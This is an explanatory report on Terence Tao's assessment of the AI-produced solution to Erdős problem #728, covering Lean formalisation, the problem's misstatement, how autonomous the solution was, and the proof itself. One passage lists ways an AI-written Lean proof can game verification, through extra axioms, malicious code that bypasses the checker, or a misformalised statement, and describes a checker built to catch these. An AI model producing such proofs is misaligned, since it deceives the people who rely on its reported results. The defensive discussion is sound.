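# Terence Tao's assessment of the AI solution of Erdős problem #728

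## What Tao said in January 2026, and the people and tools involved

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory about when one product of factorials divides another (the factorial of 5, written 5!, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5). In the first week of January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, together produced a solution. On 7 January, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, assessed it in five linked posts on the social network Mastodon. He called the solution a milestone, with several qualifications, but wrote that he was more interested in how quickly AI tools could now write and rewrite the explanation of a proof.

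Most of Tao's assessment is in its qualifications. To judge them, readers need to know what an Erdős problem is, what the label "open" means on the site that lists these problems, and how much a computer check of a proof establishes.

### The problems and the site

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed questions in papers and letters, often offering a cash prize to the first solver. The prizes ranged from $10 to several thousand, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The questions were scattered across more than a thousand papers. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them for his own use because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put a couple of hundred online as the website Erdős Problems, where each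 has a number and its own page. By 17 October 2026 the list had grown to 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved and 645 open, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

The entries range from central questions that specialists have worked on for decades to passing remarks that hardly anyone followed up. Many of the problems that AI has solved are of the second kind. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that mathematicians had forgotten these problems until the site made them popular. Erdős also stated some of his questions loosely, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before he could list it.

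Bloom prints a disclaimer under each open problem, saying that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that the literature may contain a solution he does not know. So "open" means that the people who looked have found no solution. That is good evidence that none exists if the problem is famous, since specialists would have heard of one, but an obscure problem may be listed as open only because nobody looked very hard. Between January 2024 and August 2025 the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that some of the solutions were already years old. By February 2026 the status came from a shared database that other people could update, though Bloom still manually set the colour that shows whether a problem is solved.

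In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section to each problem's page, and a community of professionals, students and amateurs formed around it. The argument over #728 took place in that problem's comment thread, which includes the announcement of the proof, the objections to it, and reports of the search for earlier work.

### Tao's place in it

Tao won the Fields Medal in 2006. According to a Quanta Magazine profile, he met Erdős at the age of ten, and in a letter supporting Tao's early admission to Princeton, Erdős later predicted that he would "develop into a first-rate mathematician".

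Tao is mainly a participant on the site. At the end of August 2025, he and Bloom launched a volunteer project to match the problems with entries in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work for number patterns. That November, he told Wouter van Doorn, an amateur who works for a customer-service company, that his argument on problem #1102 had a flaw. Van Doorn persuaded him otherwise within the day.

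Tao also started and maintains a page in the project's wiki that sorts AI contributions to the problems, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* calls him "a prominent scorekeeper" for AI in mathematics. Three weeks before the thread on #728, he wrote that he doubted current tools could reach anything like genuine artificial general intelligence. He suggested calling what they had "artificial general cleverness" instead, meaning an ability to solve hard problems by ad hoc and possibly fallible means, which becomes useful once a strict check filters the results.

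Tao both took part in the work on #728 and assessed it. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer who wrote up the proof for human readers, thanks Tao for suggesting further ideas and finding additional literature. He adds that Tao vouched for the AI's autonomy, which helped to settle the matter on the forum. The thread of 7 January is therefore an insider's account. When Tao wrote "to the best of our knowledge", "our" included people who had spent the preceding days arguing about the problem and looking for precedents.

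### GPT-5.2 Pro, Lean and Aristotle

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, spent December 2025 giving batches of Erdős problems to the newest AI models. Quanta Magazine credits both with the work on #728, while Sothanaphan names only Barreto as the operator of the systems. Barreto announced a first proof on 4 January 2026, but forum members judged that it settled only one reading of a vaguely worded question. He went back to the AI the next day, and a second proof followed on 6 January.

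The ideas came from GPT-5.2 Pro, a large language model available through ChatGPT that OpenAI had released in December. A user gives it a problem in ordinary language and gets back an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The argument may be right, nearly right, or wrong despite its confident tone, so a competent reader has to check it closely.

Lean automates most of that reading. It is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs in enough detail that a small program called the kernel can check every inference. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is called formalisation. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

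Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement as written. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but the statement in the Lean file is 2 + 2 = 4. The check will succeed without establishing anything about primes. Real misformalisations, formal statements that do not express the intended claim, are subtler, but they too can pass the check without the intended claim being proved. An employee of Harmonic wrote on Hacker News, under cod1r's post *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, that a formalised proof is beyond doubt provided that the statement has the right form.

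In February 2026 Tao listed ways an AI-written Lean certificate can be worthless. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious code to get round the checker, or the formal statement may contain a small error that lets the claim be proved on a technicality. Software can deal with the first two problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a checker that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects extra axioms and reruns the entire proof through the kernel, so that one need trust only the kernel, the checker and the sealed environment in which it runs. A person must still decide whether the trusted copy expresses the intended question. This was manageable for #728 because the formal statement, which a commenter reproduced in the discussion under cod1r's post, is fewer than ten lines of inequalities and factorials, and anyone who knows some Lean can read it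 in a few minutes. No Lean check can establish whether those lines also capture what Erdős wanted to ask.

Aristotle, which writes the Lean code, is also an AI system. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes how it works. A language model drafts an informal proof of the theorem, breaks it into short lemmas (intermediate results), translates the statement of each lemma into Lean, and uses Lean's error messages to make corrections. A search program then tries to prove the lemmas. The model proposes the next few lines of code, Lean executes them, and the search continues along the most promising branches. If the theorem still lacks a proof, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, revises the others and tries again. Using this method, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

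Aristotle can also follow an informal proof supplied by the user, and Barreto gave it GPT-5.2 Pro's argument. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the argument contained some minor errors, which Aristotle repaired without help. Because Aristotle corrected the proof as well as formalizing it, credit for the solution belongs to both systems.

### Why Tao had reason to be careful

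One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem #339 while browsing Bloom's site. It looked too easy to still be open, so he asked ChatGPT about it, and it found an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who was on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports.

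This work was useful, and given what "open" means on the site, somebody needed to do it. However, OpenAI staff publicly presented the results as Erdős problems that GPT-5 had solved. They said GPT-5 had "found" solutions, which was true only in the sense that it had located existing ones. As The Decoder points out, it had developed no new proof. Bloom objected on X on 17 October that the model had found papers he had not known about, and that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper solving the problem.

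Barreto and Price ran into similar trouble two months later, although this time the AI had at least produced an argument. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted an AI proof of problem #333 and wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully autonomously and that no human had resolved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto said this was the second time it had happened to him and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

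By January 2026, a headline saying that AI had solved an Erdős problem could mean that a chatbot had found an old paper, proved a known result again, or proved something new. Tao did not mention OpenAI's announcement in his opening post but, consistent with that history, he did note that in most earlier cases a solution had later turned up in the literature.

### The thread of 7 January

The first post opens with the claim that the application of AI tools to Erdős problems had "passed a milestone". Each part of the claim comes with a restriction, often in brackets, and each restriction can be compared with the record:

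1. AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. Here it matters what people supplied, and whether any of it was mathematics.
2. The solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it. Erdős had misformulated the question, so other people had to decide what he meant.
3. To the best of the community's knowledge, the existing literature did not contain the result, although people had located similar results with similar proofs. One more old paper could upset this, as it did for #333.
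4. The case was largely consistent with other recent ones in which AI had used "existing methods". Tao was not crediting the AI with a new technique, and the proof itself has to bear that out.

Tao qualified the third point by noting that the reconstructed version of the question was only a few months old, which "helps explain the lack of prior literature". If hardly anyone had seen the question in its present form, the lack of an earlier answer is weak evidence that it was hard. He also wrote in the post, without a similar caveat, that the solution demonstrated a "genuine increase in capability" of the tools in recent months.

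Tao then turned to exposition, the written explanation of a proof for human readers, which is the subject of most of the thread. He described how several members of the community had used various AI tools to turn the Lean proof back into prose, fill its gaps and connect it with existing research. He found an early version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", as quoted by The Decoder, though a reader could follow the main ideas. After a few more rounds, he judged the text to be "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper". In the fifth post, he said that he would still prefer people to write the essential parts of the final paper, and he envisioned many looser, AI-written versions accompanying the official one.

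Tao later added an addendum to the thread because people were quoting portions of his text out of context. He referred readers to the caveats on his wiki page about drawing broader conclusions from these problems. He did not say which quotations he had in mind, but the headline of cod1r's Hacker News post, which drew 384 comments, is a fair example. It reproduces Tao's opening claim up to the words "by AI" and leaves out the bracketed remark about feedback that comes next, along with the reconstructed question and the literature search. In an edit of 5 March 2026, Tao noted that a paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance had turned out to use very similar methods.

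## The problem Erdős intended

Tao described the AI solution as "in the spirit of the problem" because #728 as printed has a one-line answer that needs no number theory. Whether the AI solved the problem Erdős intended depends on how well other people worked out what he meant, and most of the evidence for his meaning is on two pages of a 1975 paper.

### The question as printed

In *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (1975), Erdős, Graham and colleagues studied which primes divide (2n)!/(n! × n!). Near the end they added "a few random remarks" on divisibility, one of which is the source of #728.

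The remarks start from an older result of Erdős about when a! × b! divides n!, where a, b and n are whole numbers. This can happen even if a + b is larger than n. For example, 6! × 7! = 10!, although 6 + 7 exceeds 10 by 3. Erdős had shown that the excess, a + b − n, never exceeds a fixed multiple of log n, the natural logarithm of n. That is a tight limit, since log n is only about 14 when n is a million. He had also shown that the excess reaches some smaller multiple of log n for infinitely many n.

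Counting factors of 2 shows why there is a limit. The number of times 2 divides n! is n minus the number of 1s in the binary expansion of n. So if a! × b! divides n!, the excess is at most the number of 1s in a and b together, minus the number in n. Neither a nor b can be larger than n, so each has at most about log n / log 2 binary digits, and the excess is at most a constant multiple of log n.

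Erdős and colleagues suspected that only small primes such as 2 cause this obstruction, and they asked two questions about it. One, now #729, is whether the limit disappears if small primes are ignored. The other, #728, is whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! when a + b is greater than n + c log n and both a and b are greater than εn, where ε is a small positive number.

The new factor on the right is the factorial of the excess, which has many factors of 2, 3 and 5, the primes that n! was short of. If we count the 2s again with this factor included, the size of the excess cancels out, and the only requirement left is that a and b together have at least as many binary 1s as n and the excess together. The prime 2 therefore no longer limits the excess by itself, so it is natural to ask whether the excess can be larger than the old limit.

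In the paper, this is a yes-or-no question ("Can it happen that…"). In later accounts, including Sothanaphan's, the question is how large the gap a + b − n can be.

### Two faults in the wording

If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so both sides equal n! × b!. Every number divides itself, so the divisibility holds for every b, and the gap can be as large as one likes. For example, with n = 10, a = 10 and b = 1,000, the gap is 1,000 and every printed condition holds (for any reasonable c). The printed question is therefore too trivial to have been intentional.

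The mistake is easy to understand given the older problem, in which a! × b! has to divide n! alone. That condition keeps a and b from exceeding n and rules out a = n unless b is 0 or 1. Multiplying n! by another factorial removes these limits. The authors did require a and b to be greater than εn, which would have been enough if they were thinking only of gaps of about log n. When a + b is barely more than n and b is at least εn, a can hardly be more than (1 − ε)n. But they required a + b only to be greater than n + c log n and set no upper limit. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, likewise calls the version on Bloom's website trivial because a + b need not stay close to n.

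The paper's other fault is that it does not specify the intended values of c. The wording on Bloom's site in early January described both constants as "sufficiently small".

### The forum's repair

The commenters in the thread settled on two changes. They required a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which excludes a = n, and required a solution to work when the constant C in the gap C log n is large.

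The case for a large C is strong, because the 1975 paper had already dealt with small ones. Shortly before posing the question, Erdős and colleagues remarked that (2n)! is divisible by n! times the factorial of roughly n + c log n for almost all n. They meant this for a small c, since the older limit rules out large ones. The two smaller numbers are each about half of 2n, so they easily meet the εn condition, and multiplying (2n)! by a further factorial preserves the divisibility. The answer for small c was therefore yes, with a proof they called fairly simple, so they had no reason to ask again a few lines later.

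This is also why the forum counted the AI proof of 4 January as only a partial result. GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument discarded the factor (a + b − n)!, which reduces the problem to the older one, where a large C is impossible. The second proof, two days later, kept the factor and worked for every C.

The ceiling on a and b has less direct support in the paper. Some ceiling is necessary, but Erdős might have chosen a different one. The choice matters little, because the solution takes b to be n/2 and a to be n/2 plus a multiple of log n. Sothanaphan points out that this satisfies a much stronger condition than the one the forum adopted. It is hard to think of a sensible ceiling for the original question that would allow a and b near n/2 but exclude this solution.

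The AI's theorem fully answers the question printed in the 1975 paper, where c can be any constant, but it gives only a lower bound on how large the gap can be. Tao observed that the same argument allows gaps up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n.

### What the Lean statement says

The formal statement in Google DeepMind's entry reads as follows in words. For every sufficiently small positive ε, and for every pair of constants C and C′ with 0 < C < C′, there are natural numbers a, b and n, with n positive, such that:

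- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!;
- a + b − n lies strictly between C log n and C′ log n.

People read these lines and compared them with what Erdős intended. Forum users argued over which version was right, and the entry shows a version in ordinary notation beside the code. Sothanaphan started from the Lean proof, wrote out the theorem in prose, and matched his lemmas to those in the file.

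The first of three possible concerns about the statement is that it lacks the forum's upper bound on a and b. Its upper bound on the gap serves the same purpose. Since b is greater than εn and a + b is less than n + C′ log n, a must be less than (1 − ε)n + C′ log n. The logarithm is negligible for large n, so this excludes the trivial solutions with a = n.

The remaining concerns are small n and the second worry, that the statement requires only one triple (a, b, n) where the forum wanted infinitely many. Both are resolved because the statement requires a triple in every window between C and C′. Any window contains infinitely many smaller windows that do not overlap, and each must have its own triple. There must therefore be infinitely many triples, with n becoming arbitrarily large among them, so a few small cases cannot satisfy the statement.

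The third is a well-known trap in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so a formula such as a + b − n can have an unintended meaning. Here the last condition forces a + b to be greater than n, so the subtraction works as usual.

So the Lean statement expresses the repaired question. Google DeepMind is slightly more cautious about what Erdős intended, writing in its entry that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

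### How the same thing went wrong with #124

Tao's wiki page warns about misformalisation and about misstated problems, which have an easy, unintended solution. Only five weeks earlier, Problem #124 had turned out to be misstated.

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved #124 by itself. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, records the reaction. Before anyone got excited, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, wanted confirmation that the formal statement matched Erdős's question and that nobody had already published an answer.

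The problem concerns a list made by pooling all the powers of a few whole numbers, including 1 for each. The question is whether, if the starting numbers satisfy a certain condition, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once. The powers of 2 alone (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are enough, which is how binary notation works. In general, a known test called Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive whole number can be reached if the pooled list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. Aristotle found a proof of this kind within hours.

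However, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper. They wanted to remove the low powers, including 1, and show that only finitely many numbers are then unreachable. Brown's criterion does not apply to such a list, and the AI proof appeared to give no information about the harder question. The easier version came from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. In Nguyễn's thread, Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder question in mind and miswritten it, but he called this "pure speculation". He also saw weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so Erdős and his co-authors may have missed it.

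Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, agreed that it had solved "a" version and not "the" version. Bloom planned to correct the statement on his site and keep #124 open.

Much like the proof of #124, the first proof of #728 was correct and accepted by Lean, but it settled an easier question than the one people cared about. The AI systems then proved the corrected version of #728 as well, which is why Tao can say they solved the problem in its intended spirit. The intended question is clearer for #124, because the harder version was already in print. The forum had to infer the intended form of #728 from a few neighbouring sentences, although those sentences strongly support one reading.

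### How long the problem had been open

One critic, Zeyu Zheng, objected that the corrected statement had been open for only about a day when the AI solved it. Tao had written that people obtained the reconstruction "in the last few months", which gives a very different impression.

The dates support Zheng. Sothanaphan reports that the wording on the site was still vague when Barreto announced the first proof, and that the forum agreed on the intended version only afterwards. The second proof followed within two days, so the agreed version went unanswered for at most two days, and "a few months" is too long. Tao may have been thinking of earlier work on the problem, such as the discovery of the trivial solutions, which Sothanaphan does not date.

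Zheng's objection rules out any claim that mathematicians had failed to solve #728 for fifty years, because setting a = n answers the problem as printed. It is harder to accept that the real question was only a day old. A number theorist who read the 1975 paper closely could have noticed the slip, seen from the preceding remarks that the question was meant for large constants, and solved it at any time since. Apparently nobody tried. Bloom had made the same point about #124, which people were describing as open for 30 years. He said he had not attempted it himself, and had just written it on the site and moved on.

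Joseph Myers, another participant in Nguyễn's thread, argued that problems are not simply solved or unsolved. Some are unsolved because nobody has spent much time on them, and some are much easier as literally stated than as intended. Number 728 belonged to both groups, and it was open only in the limited sense used on Bloom's site.

Tao remarked that the late repair helps explain the missing literature. For the same reason, a search for papers on #728 could find nothing even if the necessary methods had been in print for years.

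One point in the AI's favour is that GPT-5.2 Pro came out before the forum agreed on the corrected question, so the model cannot have memorised a solution from a discussion of that version. It could still have learned from several papers on closely related divisibility problems.

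## What "more or less autonomously" covers

Tao qualified the claim of autonomy twice in his opening sentence, calling the solution only "more or less" autonomous and saying it came "after some feedback from an initial attempt". Other accounts are less careful. Sothanaphan describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously", and Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, calls the proof "fully autonomous". In a heading, The Decoder credits GPT-5.2 Pro with solving the problem "on its own", omitting both Aristotle and the feedback.

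In this report, a solution is autonomous if its mathematical ideas came from AI and people only supplied the question, gave general feedback and ran the tools. For #728, people did some of the tasks involved and AI did others.

### Who did which task

| Task | Who did it for #728 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Barreto and Price |
| Fixing its meaning | Commenters on Bloom's site |
| Finding the idea | GPT-5.2 Pro |
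| Filling in the details | Aristotle, which also repaired small errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument |
| Checking | Lean checked the proof; people compared the formal statement with the intended question |
| Simplifying | Aristotle, in a further run that Boris Alexeev started on 6 January |
| Writing up | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT drafting much of the text |

The simplifying and writing up came after the proof was complete, so they have no bearing on who found it. Tao's remark that the argument allows much larger gaps was a human contribution to the mathematics, but it also came later and extended a theorem the AI systems had already proved. The doubts about autonomy concern the earlier tasks, especially what happened between the first attempt and the second.

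### The proofs of 4 and 6 January

Barreto could have contributed mathematics of his own. According to Varsity, he began working on Erdős problems in earnest in November 2025, after seeing that Aristotle had partly solved one. He thought some of the others might be within reach of an undergraduate. By early December he had solved a number theory problem without AI and had a partial result on another, and Tao had congratulated him on the forum. He then started experimenting with AI.

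On 4 January 2026 he announced the first AI proof of #728, which the forum came to regard as a partial result. Quanta Magazine dates the solution to 4 January and does not mention the second attempt, but the feedback Tao refers to came later.

On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could upgrade its argument to handle the version the forum had identified as the intended problem. The model answered yes, but that alone was weak evidence, since a language model may do so and then give a faulty argument. Barreto ran Aristotle on the new response, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of the intended version.

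### The supposed human observation

Around this time, people on the forum got the impression that the second proof relied on a mathematical observation by a human. If it had, the solution would not have been autonomous under the definition above. Barreto answered that this was a misunderstanding and that the AI had reached the result without it. Sothanaphan, who records the episode, does not say what the observation was or who made it.

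The suspicion was reasonable because several capable mathematicians were discussing #728 in public between the two attempts, and Barreto was reading their comments. He could easily have pasted a useful remark into his next prompt, perhaps without thinking of it as help.

Tao's endorsement helped settle the matter. He had taken part in the discussion, so he was well placed to judge whether a comment there contained the idea behind the proof. But Barreto operated the systems, so he knew most directly what the model had received.

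The published accounts also rely on one another. In his addendum, Tao refers readers to Sothanaphan's paper for a full summary of the situation, and the paper cites Tao's endorsement as a reason for the consensus. Both depend heavily on Barreto's word about human input. Barreto had publicly admitted his mistake over #333, which is a modest reason to trust him. The complete prompts would be better evidence. Sothanaphan links to the ChatGPT conversation he used for the write-up, but he relies on the forum thread and Barreto's clarification for the origin of the proof.

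### Whether the feedback was mathematical help

Even if Barreto did not pass on any observation, his message of 5 January gave GPT-5.2 Pro the new information that people wanted an answer to a different version of the question.

One test of whether such a message counts as mathematical help is whether someone with no idea how to prove the result could have written it. Someone could have written this one, since the forum agreed on the intended question before anyone there had a proof. If the corrected version had been on Bloom's site from the start, GPT-5.2 Pro would have received the same information as part of the problem, and nobody would have called it a hint.

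Barreto's request went slightly further than restating the question. By asking whether the model could upgrade its argument, he gave it a weak hint about strategy, since this implied that the old proof might be worth keeping as a starting point. The model still had to work out how to restore the factor (a + b − n)!, which its first argument had discarded, and how to use it.

The verdict would have been different if someone had made a more specific comment, such as telling GPT-5.2 Pro to keep that factor and use it to offset the contribution of small primes. Sothanaphan identifies this as the feature that the proof exploits, so the comment would have supplied a central idea, even if it was no longer than Barreto's request. The forum therefore needed to know whether the second attempt had used a human observation.

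### Choosing the problem and prompting the model

Choosing a problem can contribute to solving it. An experienced mathematician may recognise that an old question has become approachable, and giving an AI system that question would spare it many failed attempts on other problems.

There is little sign that Barreto and Price had this kind of insight about #728. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they started by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems chosen at random from the site. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. ChatGPT also solved #1196, a problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, after Price entered it. He told the magazine that he "didn't know what the problem was" and was just seeing what the AI could come up with.

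Trying problems in batches makes a success harder to interpret. If the pair tried many problems and announced the ones that worked, #728 alone doesn't show how often the model succeeds. That is a reason for caution about the AI's reliability, but not for crediting the proof to the people who picked the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom later avoided this kind of selection by fixing a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance and allowing each model $300 per problem. People still chose the list, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

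Barreto and Price contributed some skill in handling the model. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were, which Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting" the model. To check answers, Price gave a proposed solution to a fresh instance of the chatbot, asked it to look for mistakes, and repeated the process until he had something that looked workable.

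Without these methods, there might have been no proof. A user who typed in a problem and added that it had been open since 1975 might have got nothing useful back. But the methods contain no number theory and work the same way on any problem. Price says he lacks the mathematical understanding to verify the solutions he gets, and Quanta Magazine compares his routine to the software that AI companies use to automate this kind of repeated checking. If a program can do the same job without knowing any mathematics, it makes sense to count his work as running the tools.

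### The case for and against the label

By the definition above, the solution was autonomous. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the arguments, Aristotle corrected and formalised them, and according to Barreto, no human gave the systems a mathematical idea. Because the proof was formalised, people also didn't have to find and repair gaps, which is often how human readers end up contributing to an AI's proof. A team led by Google DeepMind used a different process when it tested an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that the site listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which examines the use of language models in formal mathematics, an AI screened the answers in ordinary language and human experts then evaluated them.

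The definition allows some human involvement. So does Tao's wiki page, which describes human involvement in standalone AI work as "non-significant".

A critic can object that this definition leaves out the hardest judgement in the case. People had to recognise that the first proof did not settle the intended question, agree on a better version and have the model try again. Clarifying the question is a small preliminary task for most problems, but it was a large part of the work on #728. Without the forum's correction, the effort might have ended with a partial result that Barreto had mistaken for a solution.

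This objection is right about the episode as a whole, but it does not show that people helped to find the proof. A mathematician who solves a question that Bloom had to reword still gets full credit for the solution, and the same standard should apply to an AI system. If Barreto's account is accurate, "autonomous" is a fair label for how the proof was found. It is the wrong label for the entire process, which includes selecting a question, understanding its intended meaning and deciding when it has been answered. Tao's "more or less" is better than "fully" because it allows for this difference.

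### A problem where people supplied more

In a later post, Tao described several ways people and AI tools had worked together on Erdős problems. In some cases, they interacted in complex ways and the AI provided crucial calculations or proofs of key steps. In others, people wrote difficult research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures.

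Problem #848 involved closer collaboration. The problem is to find how large a set of whole numbers can be if the product of any two of them, plus 1, is always a multiple of some square larger than 1. Sawhney and Sellke, the mathematicians who had used ChatGPT to search for old solutions, worked on it with GPT-5 in autumn 2025. They developed the argument themselves and took one step from the model.

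## How the proof works

The AI systems supplied the entire argument for #728. It uses fairly elementary tools, and anyone who remembers carrying digits in addition can follow most of it. The steps below come from Sothanaphan, who worked from the simplified Lean proof that Aristotle produced for Alexeev, so GPT-5.2 Pro's original argument may have differed in detail.

The theorem shows that the answer to the repaired question is yes. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and the gap, a + b − n, lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

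### From factorials to binomial coefficients

The proof uses only triples with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The condition is then that (m + k)! × m! divides (2m)! × k!. This choice of triples was fairly obvious, given the 1975 paper's remarks on divisors of (2n)!.

The condition is easier to handle in terms of binomial coefficients. The coefficient (N choose r) is the number of ways to pick r objects from N, and equals N!/(r! × (N − r)!). Dividing (2m)! × k! by (m + k)! × m! gives the same result as dividing (2m choose m) by (m+k choose k). The task is therefore to find m such that (m+k choose k) divides (2m choose m), where k is roughly a chosen multiple of log m.

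Take m = 5, for which (10 choose 5) = 252.

| k | (5+k choose k) | 252 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | 56 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 126 | 2 |

The divisibility holds for k = 2, so 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!. It fails for k = 3. It holds again for k = 4, but only because (2m−1 choose m−1) is always half of (2m choose m). That solution has a = n − 1, so it barely differs from the trivial one with a = n.

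### Counting carries

One number divides another if it has no more factors of 2 than the other, no more factors of 3, and so on for every prime. The proof can therefore deal with one prime at a time. In the example, 252 = 2² × 3² × 7 and 56 = 2³ × 7. The case k = 3 fails because 56 has three factors of 2 and 252 has only two. The extra factor comes from 8 = 2³, which is among the numbers 6, 7 and 8.

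For large m, nobody could factorise (2m choose m) by writing it out. Kummer's theorem, which dates from 1852, gives a shortcut: the number of factors of p in (2m choose m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the three primes work out as follows:

- In base 2, 5 is 101. Each 1 carries when doubled, and the 0 between them absorbs the incoming 1. There are two carries, and 252 has two factors of 2.
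- In base 3, 5 is 12. The final 2 doubles to 4, which carries. The 1 doubles to 2, and the incoming 1 makes it 3, which carries again. That gives two factors of 3.
- In base 7, 5 is a single digit. It doubles to 10, which is too big for one digit, so there is one carry and one factor of 7.

In base 5 the sum is 10 + 10 = 20, with no carries, and 252 is indeed not a multiple of 5.

Carl Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015), derives the theorem by counting the factors of p in factorials. The number of factors of p in N! is the number of multiples of p up to N, plus the number of multiples of p², plus the number of multiples of p³, and so on. For each power pʲ, there are either twice as many multiples up to 2m as up to m, or one more than twice as many. The extra one appears exactly when doubling m produces a carry out of its last j digits. So each carry adds one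 factor of p to (2m)!/(m! × m!).

The Lean file takes Kummer's theorem from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalised in Lean, so Aristotle did not need to prove it.

### What the extra factorial does

The other coefficient, (m+k choose k), is the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divided by k!. Without that division, the old limit on the gap would still apply, because the product has roughly k factors of 2. Adding m to itself in base 2 would then have to produce about k carries, and m has too few binary digits for that once k is a large multiple of log m.

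Dividing by k! removes almost all of these factors. One of the numbers m+1, …, m+k has at least as many factors of p as any of the others. The remaining numbers include no more multiples of p than the numbers from 1 to k do, and the same is true for p², p³ and every higher power. So k! has enough factors of p to cancel all those in the remaining numbers, and (m+k choose k) has at most as many factors of p as the one number left out.

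The divisibility therefore holds if, for every prime p, adding m to itself in base p produces at least as many carries as there are factors of p in any one of m+1, …, m+k. With m = 5 and k = 3, this condition fails for p = 2, because 8 has three factors of 2 and there are only two carries. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With m = 5 and k = 4, it still fails because of the 8, but 4! cancels three of the four factors of 2 in 6 × 7 × 8 × 9, and the divisibility holds.

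Sothanaphan's appendices show that dividing by k! allows larger values of k. Without that division, the product (m+1)…(m+k) divides (2m choose m) for almost every m if k is at most c log m, where c is a constant below 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.721. "Almost every" means that the proportion of exceptions among the numbers up to x shrinks to zero as x grows. If k is about c log m with c above 1/(2 log 2), the divisibility fails for almost every m. With the division by k!, c can be any positive constant. *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (2026), on a related problem, cites the result without the division.

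### Primes larger than 2k

Primes above 2k always pass the test. Suppose that pᴶ divides m + i, where i is at most k. In base p, the last J digits of m + i are then all 0. Subtracting i gives m, whose final digit is p − i and whose preceding J − 1 digits are all p − 1. Since i is less than p/2, all J of these digits are greater than p/2, so each produces a carry when m is doubled. This gives at least J carries, as many as the test requires.

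In the example with k = 2, the prime 7 divides 5 + 2, and 5 in base 7 is the single digit 7 − 2, which carries.

### Primes up to 2k

Small primes can fail the test, as 2 did for k = 3, but this is unusual for large m. Suppose m is close to 10¹⁰⁰ and k is log m rounded down, which is 230. There are then 88 primes to check, the largest being 457. In base 2, m has about 333 digits, and typically about half of them carry. Even in base 457, m has 38 digits and typically about 19 carries. Among 230 consecutive numbers, the one with the most factors of 2 usually has about eight or nine, and it is rare for any of them to have more than one factor of 457.

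A typical m therefore passes for any given prime by a wide margin. The proof has to show that some m passes for all the small primes at once. It takes a large number M, counts the values of m between M and 2M that could fail, and shows that there are too few to fill the interval.

A number can fail by having too few carries. A digit of at least p/2 produces a carry whether or not one comes in from its right, so the proof counts only these large digits. It also ignores roughly the top tenth of the digits, because the possible patterns of the lower digits are almost equally common among the numbers between M and 2M. Each lower digit is large with probability 1/2 when p is 2, and (p − 1)/(2p) when p is odd, which is at least 1/3. Counting large digits is like counting heads in independent tosses of a slightly unfair coin.

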